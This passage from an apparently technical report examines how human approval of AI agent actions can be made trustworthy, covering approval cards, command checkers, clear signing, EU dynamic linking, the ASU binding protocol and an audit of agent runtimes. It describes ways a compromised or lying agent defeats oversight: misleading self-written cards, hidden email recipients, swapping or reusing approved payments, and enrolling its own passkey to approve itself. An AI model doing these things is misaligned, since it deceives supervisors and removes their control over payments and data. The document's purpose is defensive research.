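If the displays were fully independent, the probability of an unnoticed error would be *p*² = 0.000001, a thousand times lower than with one display. Because they are not, the second display makes an unnoticed error only about ten times less likely.

Shared failures account for almost all of the total. A third display with the same common cause would shrink only the second term, which is already negligible, so the total would stay at about 0.0001. Reducing β helps much more. The total would be about 0.00002 with the 2 percent from Knight and Leveson's programs.

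Designers seldom know β for their own system. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence where a system must be extremely reliable. They don't find the subjective arguments for independence strong enough either.

### When somebody chooses the fault

The beta-factor model suits accidents, which happen at some average rate whether or not anyone benefits. But an attacker, or an agent trying to get its own request approved, looks for the part that both displays share. A shared build system that has worked perfectly for ten years adds almost nothing to β, but whoever gains control of it can falsify both displays at once.

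For an attacker, the effort matters more than the probability. If it takes c₁ to compromise the first display, c₂ to compromise the second, and cₛ to compromise the easiest part they share, then falsifying both takes

min(cₛ, c₁ + c₂)

In an invented example, an intruder needs three weeks to compromise the dashboard, twenty weeks to compromise the approval device, and two weeks to steal the administrator account that updates both. The intruder can therefore falsify both displays in two weeks. If the company gives the device its own administrator, and the displays share nothing else, falsifying both takes 23 weeks. A device that is slow to compromise adds little protection while there is a faster way to falsify both displays.

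A designer can look for such routes by listing, for each display, every component, account and supplier that could change what it shows. Anything on both lists is a possible route. For each one, the designer can assume the worst, as the NRC asks its applicants to do, by treating the shared part as already compromised and checking whether the supervisor still has anything that would reveal it. If not, the two displays count as one for that attack.

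If separate teams program the two displays, the displays are less likely to share mistakes, but this doesn't stop an intruder who steals an account that can update both. Separate administrators, build systems and update keys probably protect against intruders better than a second programming language does.

### Several approvers and one screen

Many companies require several people to approve a large payment. Suppose the screen shows the wrong account number, and each of three reviewers has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If they miss it independently and any one of them can stop the payment, it gets through with probability

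0.3³ = 0.027

or 2.7 percent. The rule for counting approvals matters a lot. If two approvals out of three are enough, the payment gets through whenever at least two reviewers miss the error, which happens 21.6 percent of the time.

If all three reviewers read the same false screen, as Bybit's signers did, even careful ones will approve the payment because the screen shows no visible error.

The earlier formula for one supervisor at the computer's screen extends to several reviewers. If the shared screen is false with probability *h*, then a bad payment gets past *n* of them with probability

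h + (1 − h) × 0.3ⁿ

If *h* is 5 percent, a figure invented for illustration, the result is about 7.6 percent with three reviewers and 5.2 percent with five. Adding more reviewers never brings it below 5 percent.

Moving one of the three reviewers to an accurate, separately implemented device works better. That reviewer can still catch the error when the shared screen is false, so the probability becomes

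0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.027 ≈ 0.041

or about 4.1 percent, which is lower than with five reviewers at one screen. If each of the three has such a device, the figure returns to 2.7 percent. But three devices of the same model share a manufacturer, and one faulty update could falsify them all.

Reviewers can also share weaknesses that have nothing to do with the screen. They may all check the account number against the same supplier file, or all overlook an account that differs from the right one in only two digits. The 2.7 percent figure is therefore probably too optimistic even when every display is accurate.

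### The costs of diversity

Shape of Code estimates that writing several independent versions of a program costs roughly as much as writing one, multiplied by the number of versions, although language models have made writing them much cheaper. Each version also has to be maintained. When the bank introduces a new kind of payment, two teams have to change two programs, and the displays may disagree until both have finished. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and that engineers would more likely duplicate only the most critical functions. An approval interface that shows five lines of text is a good candidate for duplication.

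Supervisors have to learn both displays. This is harder in a nuclear plant, where operators may need the backup controls only in an emergency, and it is one reason the NRC requires training. Supervisors who use the approval device for every large payment get regular practice.

Two displays also disagree more often than one display is wrong. With the values from the beta-factor example, a single display would be wrong for about 10 of every 10,000 requests. Two displays would both be wrong for about one request, but they would disagree on about 18. Somebody has to investigate each disagreement while the payment waits.

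Two correct displays can still disagree. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, correct programs appeared to have failed because they did the same calculation in a different order and produced slightly different numbers. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their students the same function for comparing numbers. The A310's threshold and time delay allowed for small differences between its two programs, but a threshold also hides any real error smaller than itself. Account numbers don't need a threshold, since they either match or don't, but two displays set to different time zones can show different dates for the same payment.

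Efforts to prevent such disagreements can remove the diversity that the company paid for. Knight and Leveson criticised one of the rival experiments because its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms and many of the intermediate values. This was meant to make the programs' results comparable, but the finished programs were very similar. The teams building two approval displays only need to agree on which facts about a payment both screens must show and in what format, and each team can design the rest on its own.

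## Deciding what the screen shows

An approval device displays whatever text it receives, so its designers have to decide where the text comes from. The easiest source is the agent, which can describe its own request in fluent sentences on a *requester-written card*. On an *action-derived card*, trusted software writes the text from the action descriptor. Kodathala and colleagues examined the code and documentation of ten toolkits for building agents and concluded that most leave the card to the developers who use them. Only one, OpenClaw, came with a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text.

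### From a request to a card

Trusted software needs five steps to turn the agent's payment order into a card:

1. *Capture.* It takes the order that the bank will run and ignores the agent's message about it.
2. *Normalise.* It rewrites the order in a standard form, for example by removing spaces from the account number. Two orders for the same payment then produce the same record.
3. *Decode.* It works out what the values mean: this is a payment, this number is the amount, and this one is the receiving account.
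4. *Select.* It chooses the facts that the supervisor needs.
5. *Draw.* It lays those facts out so that no value can pass for something else.

A mistake in an early step is hard to notice later because the card will look as tidy as a correct one. If the software captures the wrong order, it will show a clear and complete description of a payment that nobody is about to make.

ASU, the approval system that Kodathala and colleagues built, converts requests to a strict standard form. It writes email addresses in lower case and file locations in full. Every tool the agent can use must declare its inputs and their types in advance, and ASU rejects any request that contains an undeclared input. A request may include only one amount and one currency, and ASU never adds amounts together. This matters in one test case, which moves 880 but has a memo that gives a net figure of 80. A card showing the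 net figure would have hidden most of the payment.

A payment is easy to decode because it has only a few fields, each with a fixed meaning. Commands, web forms and cryptocurrency transactions are harder to decode, and much of the recent research is about them.

### Where each line comes from

A card for the payment to the unfamiliar account might contain these five lines:

| Line on the card | Source | Kind of information |
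|---|---|---|
| Pay 40,000.00 EUR | The order | Computed from the action |
| To account ending in 81 | The order | Computed from the action |
| First payment to this account | The bank's payment records | Obtained independently |
| Requested by: accounts department | The agent | Claim by the requesting system |
| "Monthly invoice, as usual" | The agent | Claim by the requesting system |

The lines computed from the action are correct if the trusted software works correctly. The line about a first payment also depends on the bank's records being accurate. The agent's two lines show only what the agent wrote.

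Designers can easily overlook an agent's claim when it looks like a technical detail. ASU records whether a request came from the user or from the agent acting alone, but only the agent supplies this information, so the card labels it as asserted by the agent and not verified. In one test, the agent falsely claimed that the user had asked for a change to its stored memory, and the change went through without approval.

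Independent information can also be false, and it can mislead the supervisor even when the card describes the action accurately. Suppose the card's third line is replaced with "Known supplier" because the account ending in 81 is in the company's supplier file, but the agent added it to that file yesterday. The amount and account are still correct, and the software has copied the file correctly, but the supervisor will probably read the two reassuring words and skip the twenty digits.

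The sample card for the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for purchases by AI agents, has a milder form of this problem. Kodathala and colleagues found that the card shows a name the merchant chose, while the approval applies to the merchant's identification number, so two different merchants could look the same. This weakness is in the sample card, and the protocol itself already calls for a trusted display.

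For each piece of context, a designer can ask who is able to change its source. If the agent can, the line belongs with the agent's claims, even if it comes from an official company database. If other people can, the card could name the source and show when the entry last changed. "Supplier A, according to the supplier file, account added yesterday" would give the supervisor a reason to phone the supplier.

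### Six rules for drawing the card

A requesting system that can't write the card can still choose some of the values on it, such as a file name or the text of a message. Kodathala and colleagues designed ASU's card so that these values can't distort the rest:

1. The card puts values in quotation marks and shows their type, so that the word "true" doesn't look like the setting *true*. Two different actions must never produce the same card.
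2. Unusual or invisible characters appear as visible codes with a warning. A long run of blanks shrinks to a marker that gives its length, and the card cuts long values short, with a warning and a button to see the rest.
3. Names that the agent chose for its inputs appear only in a separate section, each with a fixed prefix. The agent therefore can't create a line that looks like one of the card's own labels.
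4. Every recipient, account, web address and file location counts as a target. The title lists all of them, and the system checks whether each recipient is new.
5. The card flags any command that hands program code directly to software that will run it.
6. The agent's explanation is labelled as untrusted and stays folded away until the approver opens it.

A test of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, shows what can happen without the first rule. The protocol lets a tool's server write a question for the user's software to display. Kodathala and colleagues prepared two payments, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another. The user's software received the same question for both, and both payments ran after the answer "accept". The test concerns only the protocol's ordinary mode for questions, and the standard directs sensitive ones to a different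 mode.

The fourth rule matters most in the email example. A user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent prepares the email but adds a blind copy to an outside address. The card written by the requester correctly lists the file, the boss's address and the subject line, but omits the blind copy. The card derived from the action shows both addresses in its title and includes a warning that there are two recipients.

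Kodathala and colleagues showed both cards, along with the user's original request, to 15 current language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved the requester-written card and refused the action-derived one. One model approved the requester-written card on the grounds that the action matched the request "exactly", but refused the other because the user had never asked for the second recipient.

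The 15 approvals are unsurprising, since the card written by the requester contained nothing to object to. The refusals are more informative, because the card derived from the action also included the agent's innocent description, and the models gave more weight to the recipient list. But this was a single hand-built example, and a person who approves thirty emails a day may not read every line of a short card, as language models do.

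### How much to show

The full card for that one email has more than a dozen lines, even in the abridged version Kodathala and colleagues print. It includes the session's identifier and the descriptor's fingerprint, a long string of characters, neither of which helps a person decide. A designer might reasonably want to cut the card to the essentials.

Traditional devices for approving bank transfers show little more than the payee and the amount. Kodathala and colleagues tested a similarly minimal approval card on the AgentDojo tasks, with the agent describing its actions honestly. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the full card. The smaller card omitted an email's subject, text and any additional recipients, so the approver couldn't spot problems in them.

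The approver in this comparison was a program. It read the title, the targets, the amount and the warnings, and it missed each kind of difference with a probability the researchers chose. For example, it missed a changed name before the @ sign 20 percent of the time, but a clearly different web host only 5 percent. The comparison's two rates depend on these assumptions, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

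Payee and amount may be enough for approving payments. In another run, the agent lied about its actions, and a simulated approver compared every visible field without error. On the banking tasks, the small card, which showed only payee and amount, let through 1 percent of the attacks, and the full card let through none. An approver would learn very little from those two fields about an email or a deleted file, so the fields shown have to depend on the kind of action.

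A fuller card also gives approvers more to object to. When the 15 language models saw the full card, they refused harmless requests 103 times. In 88 of those cases, they objected to the words "report placeholder", which the researchers had written where the text of the email should have been. The requester-written card didn't show that text, so no model objected to it there. This was partly a fault in the test materials, but real messages also contain odd-looking details, and needless refusals waste people's time.

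A designer can choose the fields by checking, for each value in the descriptor, whether changing it could turn an acceptable action into a harmful one. The receiving account and the text of an email both pass this test. The email may be long, so the card has to show at least its beginning and make clear how much is missing. A value that fails the test, such as the session's identifier, can stay off the screen and still be part of the record that the approval signs.

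### Whether to show the agent's explanation

The agent's explanation is often the only line on the card that gives a reason for the payment, which may make it the most useful line. But the agent can write anything there, so it may instead be the most dangerous.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the worst case with a simulated approver that accepts any agent text on the card as true. The agent claimed to be carrying out the user's task but requested something else. Attacks on the full card succeeded 54% of the time with the agent's explanation and 5% of the time without it. The rate was also 54% for the requester-written card, so the full card's trusted fields gave this approver no added protection when the explanation was present.

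For the same approver, the card with only payee and amount had a rate of 0.18. It did better than the full card with the agent's explanation, because it had no room for one, but worse than the full card without the explanation. Removing the explanation helped this approver far more than adding fields did.

The language models behaved differently. When the researchers removed the explanation from the full card, no model changed its decision on more than 2 of 34 requests, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The models evidently relied on the trusted fields when they had them.

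Human supervisors probably fall somewhere between these cases, but neither test measured where. The simulated approver is an extreme case by design, because it ignores all the other lines. It also treats a folded explanation as if it were open, so the test can't detect any benefit from the sixth rule's folding. A supervisor who has to tap the screen to read the agent's reasons might look at the account number first.

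One argument for keeping the agent's explanation on the screen is that a supervisor who sees a transfer of 40,000 euros with no reason given may ask the agent in a chat window. The answer there will be just as unreliable and won't carry a warning label.

The screen can often show better evidence than the agent's account. If a person asked for the action, trusted software can record their words and display them beside the card, as the researchers did for the language models. If the agent pays invoices under a standing instruction, it could supply just an invoice number, and trusted software would fetch the invoice from an archive that the agent can't edit. The agent would still choose which invoice to cite, but the supplier, amount and account would come from an independent source.

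### Commands that software cannot fully decode

Coding agents run commands on a computer, and a short command can start a long program whose effects depend on other files. Weng designed a checking program that sits between such an agent and the computer and generates the card from the command itself. In one example, the agent describes its action as "Apply the recommended editor settings", but the card shows that the command downloads code from a named address and runs it.

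The checking program first strips out padding and unpacks encoded text. It then looks for actions that matter for security, such as contacting an outside address, accessing stored passwords, deleting data irreversibly, and making changes outside the project's folder. If the command runs a script, the program also reads the script. It labels commands it can't classify *uninspectable* and leaves the decision to the supervisor. Commands from a list of trusted tools run without a prompt if the program finds nothing dangerous in them.

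Weng defines a *silent approval bypass* as a security-relevant action that runs even though the card neither revealed the relevant fact nor flagged the action as uninspectable or high-risk. The design is meant to eliminate such cases, but not to explain every command, which no software can do.

Weng used two public collections compiled by others to measure how close a prototype came. One lists ways to misuse ordinary programs, and the other gives everyday examples of their use. The table combines the published figures with some percentages calculated from them.

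| What the prototype did | 1,330 risky commands | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Let the command pass silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Asked, and named a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asked, and marked it uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |

The prototype flagged 90 percent of the risky commands, but for about two-thirds of those the card showed only that the software couldn't determine what the command would do. A supervisor would learn little from this label, because ordinary commands received it even more often. Risky commands were also more likely than ordinary ones to pass without a prompt. This is probably largely because the risky and ordinary commands came from collections that cover different programs. The risky commands misuse common tools, which are more likely to be on the trusted list.

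All the silent passes came from tools on that list. Some were fairly harmless, and 85 of the 133 only wrote files to temporary folders. Of all ordinary commands, 83.4 percent were marked uninspectable only because the tool wasn't on the list. If a company adds tools to the list, its supervisors see fewer prompts, but more risky commands pass unseen. If it removes tools, almost every command needs approval.

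Better decoding helps a little. Weng extended the prototype to recognise more kinds of file changes and password access, which reduced silent passes from 15.0 to 10.0 percent. None of Weng's own 22 malicious cases passed silently. Weng warns against trusting this result because an earlier version also scored perfectly on its author's tests but missed common kinds of misuse. The prototype only decodes commands and checks that the approved command is the one that runs. Weng assumes that the agent can't bypass it or tamper with the approval prompt.

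A company may be able to avoid much of the problem by giving its agent narrower tools. An agent that pays invoices doesn't need to run arbitrary commands. If it can only fill in an order with a payee, an amount and a date, trusted software can decode every request completely. ASU moves in this direction by requiring tools to declare their inputs, and it always requires approval when a tool has no such declaration. Agents that write and test software can't easily work this way, because they have to run new code.

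### Cards for actions on web pages

Some agents operate a web browser for their user, filling in forms and pressing buttons. The page's author chooses what each button says, so an approval card based on the label can be false even if the agent is honest. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, give the example of a user who asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft, on a page where the button labelled "Save draft" actually sends 5,000 to a stranger. If the card repeats that label, the user could approve the payment while believing they are only saving a draft.

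The system reads the form behind the button. Just before the agent submits anything, trusted software in the browser records the type of action, the website that will receive the form, the recipient, the amount and any attached file. It then compares these facts with the user's typed instruction. If the instruction doesn't mention the outside recipient or the amount, or doesn't ask for anything to be sent or changed, the approval card warns of elevated risk. The card appears in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't draw, and its most prominent button is "Deny".

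Irshad and colleagues tested this with 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. They used several language models as the agent and a simple program in place of the human approver.

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Card based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The label-based card was almost as bad as having no approval. The Verifiable Action Card stopped every attack and never blocked a legitimate task, so the unfinished tasks were the agents' failures.

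The paper's abstract and results section give attack success rates of 68 to 100 percent across models for agents without the card, but its list of contributions gives 80 to 100 percent. The results for individual models support the wider range, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 68 percent. The 100 percent rate comes from a model with only seven trials.

The zero also depends on how the simulated human behaved, since it refused every card that warned of elevated risk and approved all the others. In one kind of attack, the card looked harmless because the page swapped the recipient only after approval, but the software detected the change and stopped the submission. For the other kinds that reached the approval step, the experiment shows that the software raised a warning, but not whether a person would heed it. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the two cards to accurate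 content because, they say, the same human judged both. But their published procedure gives the simulated human different rules for each card. With the label-based card, it looked for alarming words such as "transfer" and received no risk warning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the warning rather than the facts on the card.

The software can also decode only the information in the form. It recognises a recipient by the field's name or by the shape of an email address, and the page's author chooses the field names. The published procedure keeps only one recipient per form, so a card produced this way could miss an extra recipient of the kind that the fourth ASU rule puts in the title. The form also doesn't show what the website will do with it after receiving it.

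### Blind signing and clear signing

Hardware wallets have had a trusted screen for years, but it often shows nothing the owner can read. Many cryptocurrency transactions call a *smart contract*, which is a program stored on a blockchain. The call is a long string of characters that encodes which function to run and with which values. Trezor's *Clear Signing*, a help page from a hardware wallet maker, explains that the computer's screen shows a readable description that malicious software could have altered. The wallet's protected screen shows only a code or the words "Data Present", so owners who approve the request have to rely on the computer's screen. This is called *blind signing*, and Bybit's signers did it.

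With *clear signing*, the wallet decodes the call and displays it in plain language. An earlier Ethereum standard, EIP-712, let applications send the wallet labelled fields instead of raw code. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls that standard a step forward but not enough. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* describes problems with two other remedies. If software simulates the transaction and reports the result, a legitimate transfer to another blockchain may look like a total loss. A wallet can also read the contract's own list of functions, but a malicious contract can publish a deceptive one.

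The newer standard, *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), defines a format for description files, each of which specifies how a wallet should display calls to a particular contract. Each file has three parts. The first identifies the contract and blockchain the file applies to, which the wallet must check before using the file. The second holds background information, such as the name of the contract's owner, and the third contains the display instructions.

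A payment of 40,000 USDC, a token worth about one dollar, might become readable like this:

| In the transaction | Instruction in the file | On the wallet's screen |
|---|---|---|
| The function "transfer" | Show the purpose as "Send" | Send |
| 40000000000 | Show as an amount of this token | Amount: 40,000 USDC |
| A long address | Show as an address or a trusted name | To: the recipient |

The wallet needs information from outside the transaction to display the second line correctly. USDC amounts are recorded in millionths, so the wallet has to divide the number by a million, but the transaction doesn't include that divisor. If the wallet used nine decimal places instead of six, it would show 40 USDC instead of 40,000. This kind of mistake is easy to make. Trezor's own example of the benefit of clear signing shows a raw value of 1000000 as "1,000 USDC", when it is really 1 USDC.

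The format is deliberately simple. Sourcify, a project that verifies the source code of smart contracts, says in its *Introduction to ERC-7730* that the files can't contain a full programming language because wallets need to stay small and isolated. As a result, the format can't describe some transactions. Sourcify guesses that it can handle "maybe 99%" of cases, but offers no measurement.

### Who writes and checks the descriptions

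Castillo and colleagues expect an application's developers to write its description file, since they know best what each function does. But developers also have the most to gain from a flattering description. A dishonest developer could label a function that hands over control of a wallet as "Claim reward", and even a perfectly secure device would display those words. Clear signing therefore moves some of the trust from the web page to whoever wrote the file and whoever checked it.

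Anyone can contribute a file. *Implement ERC-7730*, a guide for developers, describes the usual process. The contributor submits the file to a public registry, where it goes through automated checks. The registry's maintainers coordinate the submission, and independent reviewers can also take part. Reviewers can publish signed statements that a file is accurate. The makers of each wallet then decide whose statements to accept, as Bruikman (2026) explains in *Clear Signing*, the Ethereum Foundation's announcement. Wallet owners depend on that choice, probably without knowing who the reviewers are.

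Reviewers can also make mistakes, so somebody has to be able to withdraw a bad file. In *EIP-7730*, the standard's discussion thread, one participant argues that reviewers can revoke their statements, after which wallets will stop showing the description. Another replies that this isn't always enough and proposes a separate status for files removed as malicious. The difference matters to the person holding the device, because a missing description could mean that nobody has written one yet, whereas a removal for malice is a reason to refuse.

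### Adoption in 2026

Ledger introduced clear signing in 2023 and handed its stewardship to the Ethereum Foundation on 12 May 2026, so that no single manufacturer would control the registry. That month, the cryptocurrency news site Bankless reported that more than 40 projects had published description files. One of them was Safe, whose web page had misled Bybit's signers. Trezor has since added clear signing to four of its models.

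Coverage remains patchy. If a contract has no file in the registry, a Trezor shows the old unreadable display and a warning. When a transaction starts in another company's wallet, Ledger's devices show a clear description only if that company has an agreement with Ledger. The standard is still a draft, and the software is behind it. Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* says that its tools and the registry use version 1, which Castillo and colleagues now list as deprecated.

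Trezor tells customers that it is normal to see both readable and unreadable requests in one session. This is accurate, but it gets people used to approving requests they can't read. A company that uses such a device to supervise an agent could be stricter and refuse any request that comes without a description.

If many wallets adopted that rule, whoever controls the registry would in effect decide which contracts people can use. The proposal *ERC-8283* warns that the registry could become a "bottlenecked whitelist" and suggests storing the description files on the blockchain, where anyone could add one without permission. That would remove the bottleneck, but wallets would still have to decide which files to trust. The problem is smaller for a company whose agent uses only a few contracts, because its staff can check the files for those contracts before the agent starts work.

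## Binding the approval to the action that runs

Even if the card is accurate, somebody can change the order after the supervisor approves it. *Binding* guarantees that an approval lets only the exact approved action run. European banks had to provide a limited form of binding for online payments before anyone proposed it for AI agents.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers cases where a bank must confirm a payer's identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a PIN and a phone. The check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. For remote payments, Article 5 adds *dynamic linking*, which has four requirements:

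- the bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee;
- the code is specific to that amount and payee;
- the code that the bank accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer agreed to;
- any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the displayed information throughout the process, so the rule covers the screen as well as the binding.

Suppose the supervisor confirms a payment of 40,000 euros to the supplier's account, which ends in 27, and somebody then changes the destination to the account ending in 81. The code should stop working, but the regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* answers a question about handheld devices that accept only digits, although European account numbers also contain letters. It allows the code to include a meaningful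 part of the account number or none of it, provided the bank meets all four requirements.

A code without any account number can meet the dynamic linking requirements if the bank stores it with the order and refuses it for any other. The European Banking Authority's *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking* confirms that the payer's device needn't compute the code. This design stops the agent from changing the account, but the binding exists only in the bank's records, so in a dispute the company has to rely on the bank for evidence of what its supervisor approved.

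A company that pays invoices in batches gets weaker protection. The code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees. If the supervisor approves 30,000 euros to supplier A and 10,000 to supplier B, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the payees. A hash of the whole file would detect the swap, even in a batch with thousands of lines, which no supervisor could read in full.

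Businesses also can't assume that their bank uses dynamic linking. The regulation exempts payment systems reserved for corporate customers if the authorities consider them at least as secure.

The European Union is now replacing these rules. An April 2026 text of the new regulation from the Council of the EU keeps dynamic linking for remote payment orders. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position in late October 2026 and that the European Parliament plans to vote on 14 December. Most provisions would apply from late 2028 or 2029. The new regulation also extends a check of the payee's name to all credit transfers. Euro-area banks have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025. The check could warn the supervisor that the account ending in 81 doesn't belong to the supplier, which binding can't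 do.

### Signing a transaction with a login key

The FIDO standards for logging in with a security key or phone also include a way to approve a single transaction, which Lindemann and Leddy (2020) describe in *FIDO Transaction Confirmation*. The bank sends a challenge and the transaction, as text or an image, to the *authenticator*, the hardware or software that holds the user's key. After the user reads and confirms the transaction, the authenticator signs a response that includes a hash of the transaction, and the bank checks the response.

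The standard allows different components to draw the text. If the authenticator draws it, the same component displays the transaction and computes the hash, and it can send the bank evidence of how it protects the display. If the browser or operating system draws it, the authenticator receives only the hash and can't verify what the user saw. The signature is valid either way, so the bank has to look up the authenticator's model to find out which component drew the text. In 2020, the procedure worked in phone and smartwatch apps, and Lindemann and Leddy were asking companies for use cases that might persuade browser makers to support it.

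*WebAuthn* is a standard that lets a website register a key, called a *passkey*, on the user's device. When the user logs in, the site sends a challenge. The authenticator, which holds the key, signs some data of its own together with a hash of the browser's data, which contains the challenge and the site's address. It doesn't display the challenge, which makes sense for a login because the challenge is normally a random value that only prevents someone from reusing an old response.

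A designer can replace the random challenge with a hash of a payment, so that the signature covers that payment. But the authenticator still doesn't display the hash, and nobody could read an account number from it if it did. The supervisor has to rely on the web page, which controls both the payment shown and the challenge signed.

### The ASU protocol, step by step

ASU, the approval system built by Kodathala and colleagues, uses a passkey in this way. A *gateway*, which runs on a separate computer that the agent can't reach, receives every consequential request and carries out the approved ones. A payment goes through these steps:

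1. *Request.* The agent sends the order to the gateway, with an explanation if it wants.
2. *Descriptor.* The gateway converts the order into an action descriptor, Δ. This also records the session, the time of issue and the time of expiry, but not the agent's explanation.
3. *Digest.* The gateway writes Δ in *canonical JSON*, a text format that allows only one way to write each record, and computes its hash, or digest:

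   h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

   JCS stands for the conversion to canonical JSON, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function.
4. *Policy.* The gateway's rules allow the order, refuse it or hold it for approval. If the gateway holds it, the agent receives only an identifier, *id*.
5. *Challenge.* The gateway combines the digest with three other values and a fixed protocol label:

   c = SHA-256(JCS({label, h, id, n, g}))

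Here *n* is a *nonce*, a value used only once, and *g* is the digest of a standing permission, if the supervisor grants one.
6. *Signature.* The supervisor opens the approval page on their phone and reads the card, which the gateway generates from Δ. If they approve, the phone verifies their identity and signs *c*.
7. *Check.* The gateway checks the signature with the supervisor's public key and keeps the signature as a receipt.
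8. *Execution.* The agent returns with *id*. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored descriptor.

The identifier and nonce make each signature specific to one approval, so today's signature doesn't approve an identical payment tomorrow. Canonical JSON labels each value to keep the values separate. If the gateway simply joined them together, identifier 12 with nonce 3 and identifier 1 with nonce 23 would both give 123, and one signature would be valid for both.

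### When somebody changes the account number

In the payment example, what happens depends on when the agent switches from the account ending in 27 to the one ending in 81.

| When the agent makes the change | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before it sends the order | The card shows the account ending in 81, and the supervisor has to notice |
| While the card is waiting for an answer | The stored order stays the same, and the changed one needs its own approval |
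| After the supervisor approves the account ending in 27 | The new order has a different digest, so the gateway reports a mismatch and pays nothing |
| After the gateway has paid | The approval is already used, so the gateway refuses a second payment |

The agent doesn't have to resend the order in step 8. If it sends only the identifier, the gateway uses its own stored copy of the order to pay the account ending in 27.

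Kodathala and colleagues tested these cases with a simulated agent that was fully compromised. When the approval covered a whole session instead of one action, changing the order after approval and reusing an approval both worked every time. Changing the order also worked every time against one-time codes, because such a code doesn't specify what is being approved. Neither attack worked against ASU. They had expected these results, since an approval bound to one action can't be used for another.

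ASU binds the approval to more details of the order than European law requires. The digest covers every value in the order, so changing the payment reference or currency would also cause a mismatch.

### What the proof establishes

Kodathala and colleagues also checked a mathematical model of ASU with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a protocol has a stated property and can return an attack if it doesn't. In the model, the agent chooses every request, sees everything the gateway returns, including the signatures, and can send the gateway any message. The model doesn't limit the number of sessions.

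The proof relies on three assumptions:

- *The supervisor reads the card.* They decide from its trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation.
- *Enrolment is closed.* Only the person who holds the device can register a supervisor's first passkey.
- *The page is honest.* It shows the card that belongs to the challenge it gives the phone to sign.

Not every result needs all three.

| Proven property | Assumptions it needs |
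|---|---|
| An action runs only if the supervisor approved it beforehand | All three |
| An action runs only if the supervisor's phone signed its digest | Closed enrolment |
| Each approval runs at most one action | None |
| Anyone with the public key can verify which digest the phone signed | Closed enrolment |
| A valid receipt means the supervisor approved the action | All three |

Kodathala and colleagues removed the assumptions one at a time to show that each is necessary, and Tamarin found an attack each time. Without the first assumption, the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice. The supervisor approves it, and the phone validly signs the payment of 500. Without closed enrolment, the agent registers its own passkey under the name of a supervisor who has none, then approves its own requests.

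A false page could show the supervisor one card while the phone signs the challenge for another. The agent can't cause this alone, because the page comes from the gateway, but the possibility matters in a dispute. If money went to the account ending in 81, the receipt would prove that the supervisor's phone signed that payment, but the supervisor could still claim that the page showed one ending in 27. A device that both displays the payment and signs what it displays, such as the Wultra Talisman, gives better evidence of what the supervisor saw.

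The proof covers the model, not the gateway's code, so a programming mistake could still break the binding. The model also leaves out expiry times and assumes that two different actions never produce the same card, which the developers checked only by automated testing.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Most developers rely on the toolkit that runs the agent, its *runtime*, to pause it for approval rather than building their own gateway. In their October 2026 paper, Kodathala and colleagues also audited binding in the ten toolkits whose approval cards they had examined. They tested nine and only read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw.

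A runtime passed the binding test if no one could change an approved action by resuming the paused agent or editing its saved state. It partly passed if only someone with access to the saved state could change the action. It failed if the ordinary way of resuming the agent, or other code in the same program, could change it.

| Runtime | Version | Binds the approval to the action | Approval works only once |
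|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | Yes | Partly |
| AutoGen AgentChat (code approval) | 0.7.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Model Context Protocol SDK | 2.3.0 | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | Partly | Partly |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | No | Partly |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | No | Partly |
| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | No | Partly |
| CrewAI (check before each tool call) | 1.15.27 | No (low severity) | Yes |
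| OpenClaw | 2026.10.3 | Partly (code reading only) | Partly (code reading only) |
| smolagents | 1.26.0 | No built-in approval | No built-in approval |

Of the eight runtimes with measurable binding, three bound the approval fully, one partly and four not at all. "Partly" in the last column means that the runtime records that an approval has been used but loses that record if someone restores an earlier saved state. In the payment example, the supplier could then be paid twice on one approval. Storing a nonce where restoring the agent's saved state can't overwrite it would prevent this.

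The "yes" for the Model Context Protocol is generous. The action's details stay on the server, so nobody can change them through the user's answer. But elsewhere in the paper, Kodathala and colleagues rate the protocol only partly safe against changes after approval, because the answer isn't tied to a particular action.

An earlier paper had reported that Agno allowed changes after approval in versions up to 3.0.9, and the audit found the same weakness in 3.1.3, the latest version it measured.

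None of the runtimes produces an approval record that a third party could verify. They store the approval as an unsigned value, such as "true", in the agent's saved state, so an auditor can't tell whether a supervisor approved the payment or somebody edited that state. This finding comes from reading the runtimes' documentation and code.

The audit covers what developers get by default. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a careful team can close several of the gaps, for example by letting only a trusted service resume the agent. They prepared tests for three proprietary coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, but did not run them.

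### Four other designs

Kodathala and colleagues don't claim to have invented binding for agents, and they compare ASU with several existing designs. Four of these differ in ways that matter to a company choosing one.

| Design | What the approver signs | Who draws the screen | Who can verify the record |
|---|---|---|---|
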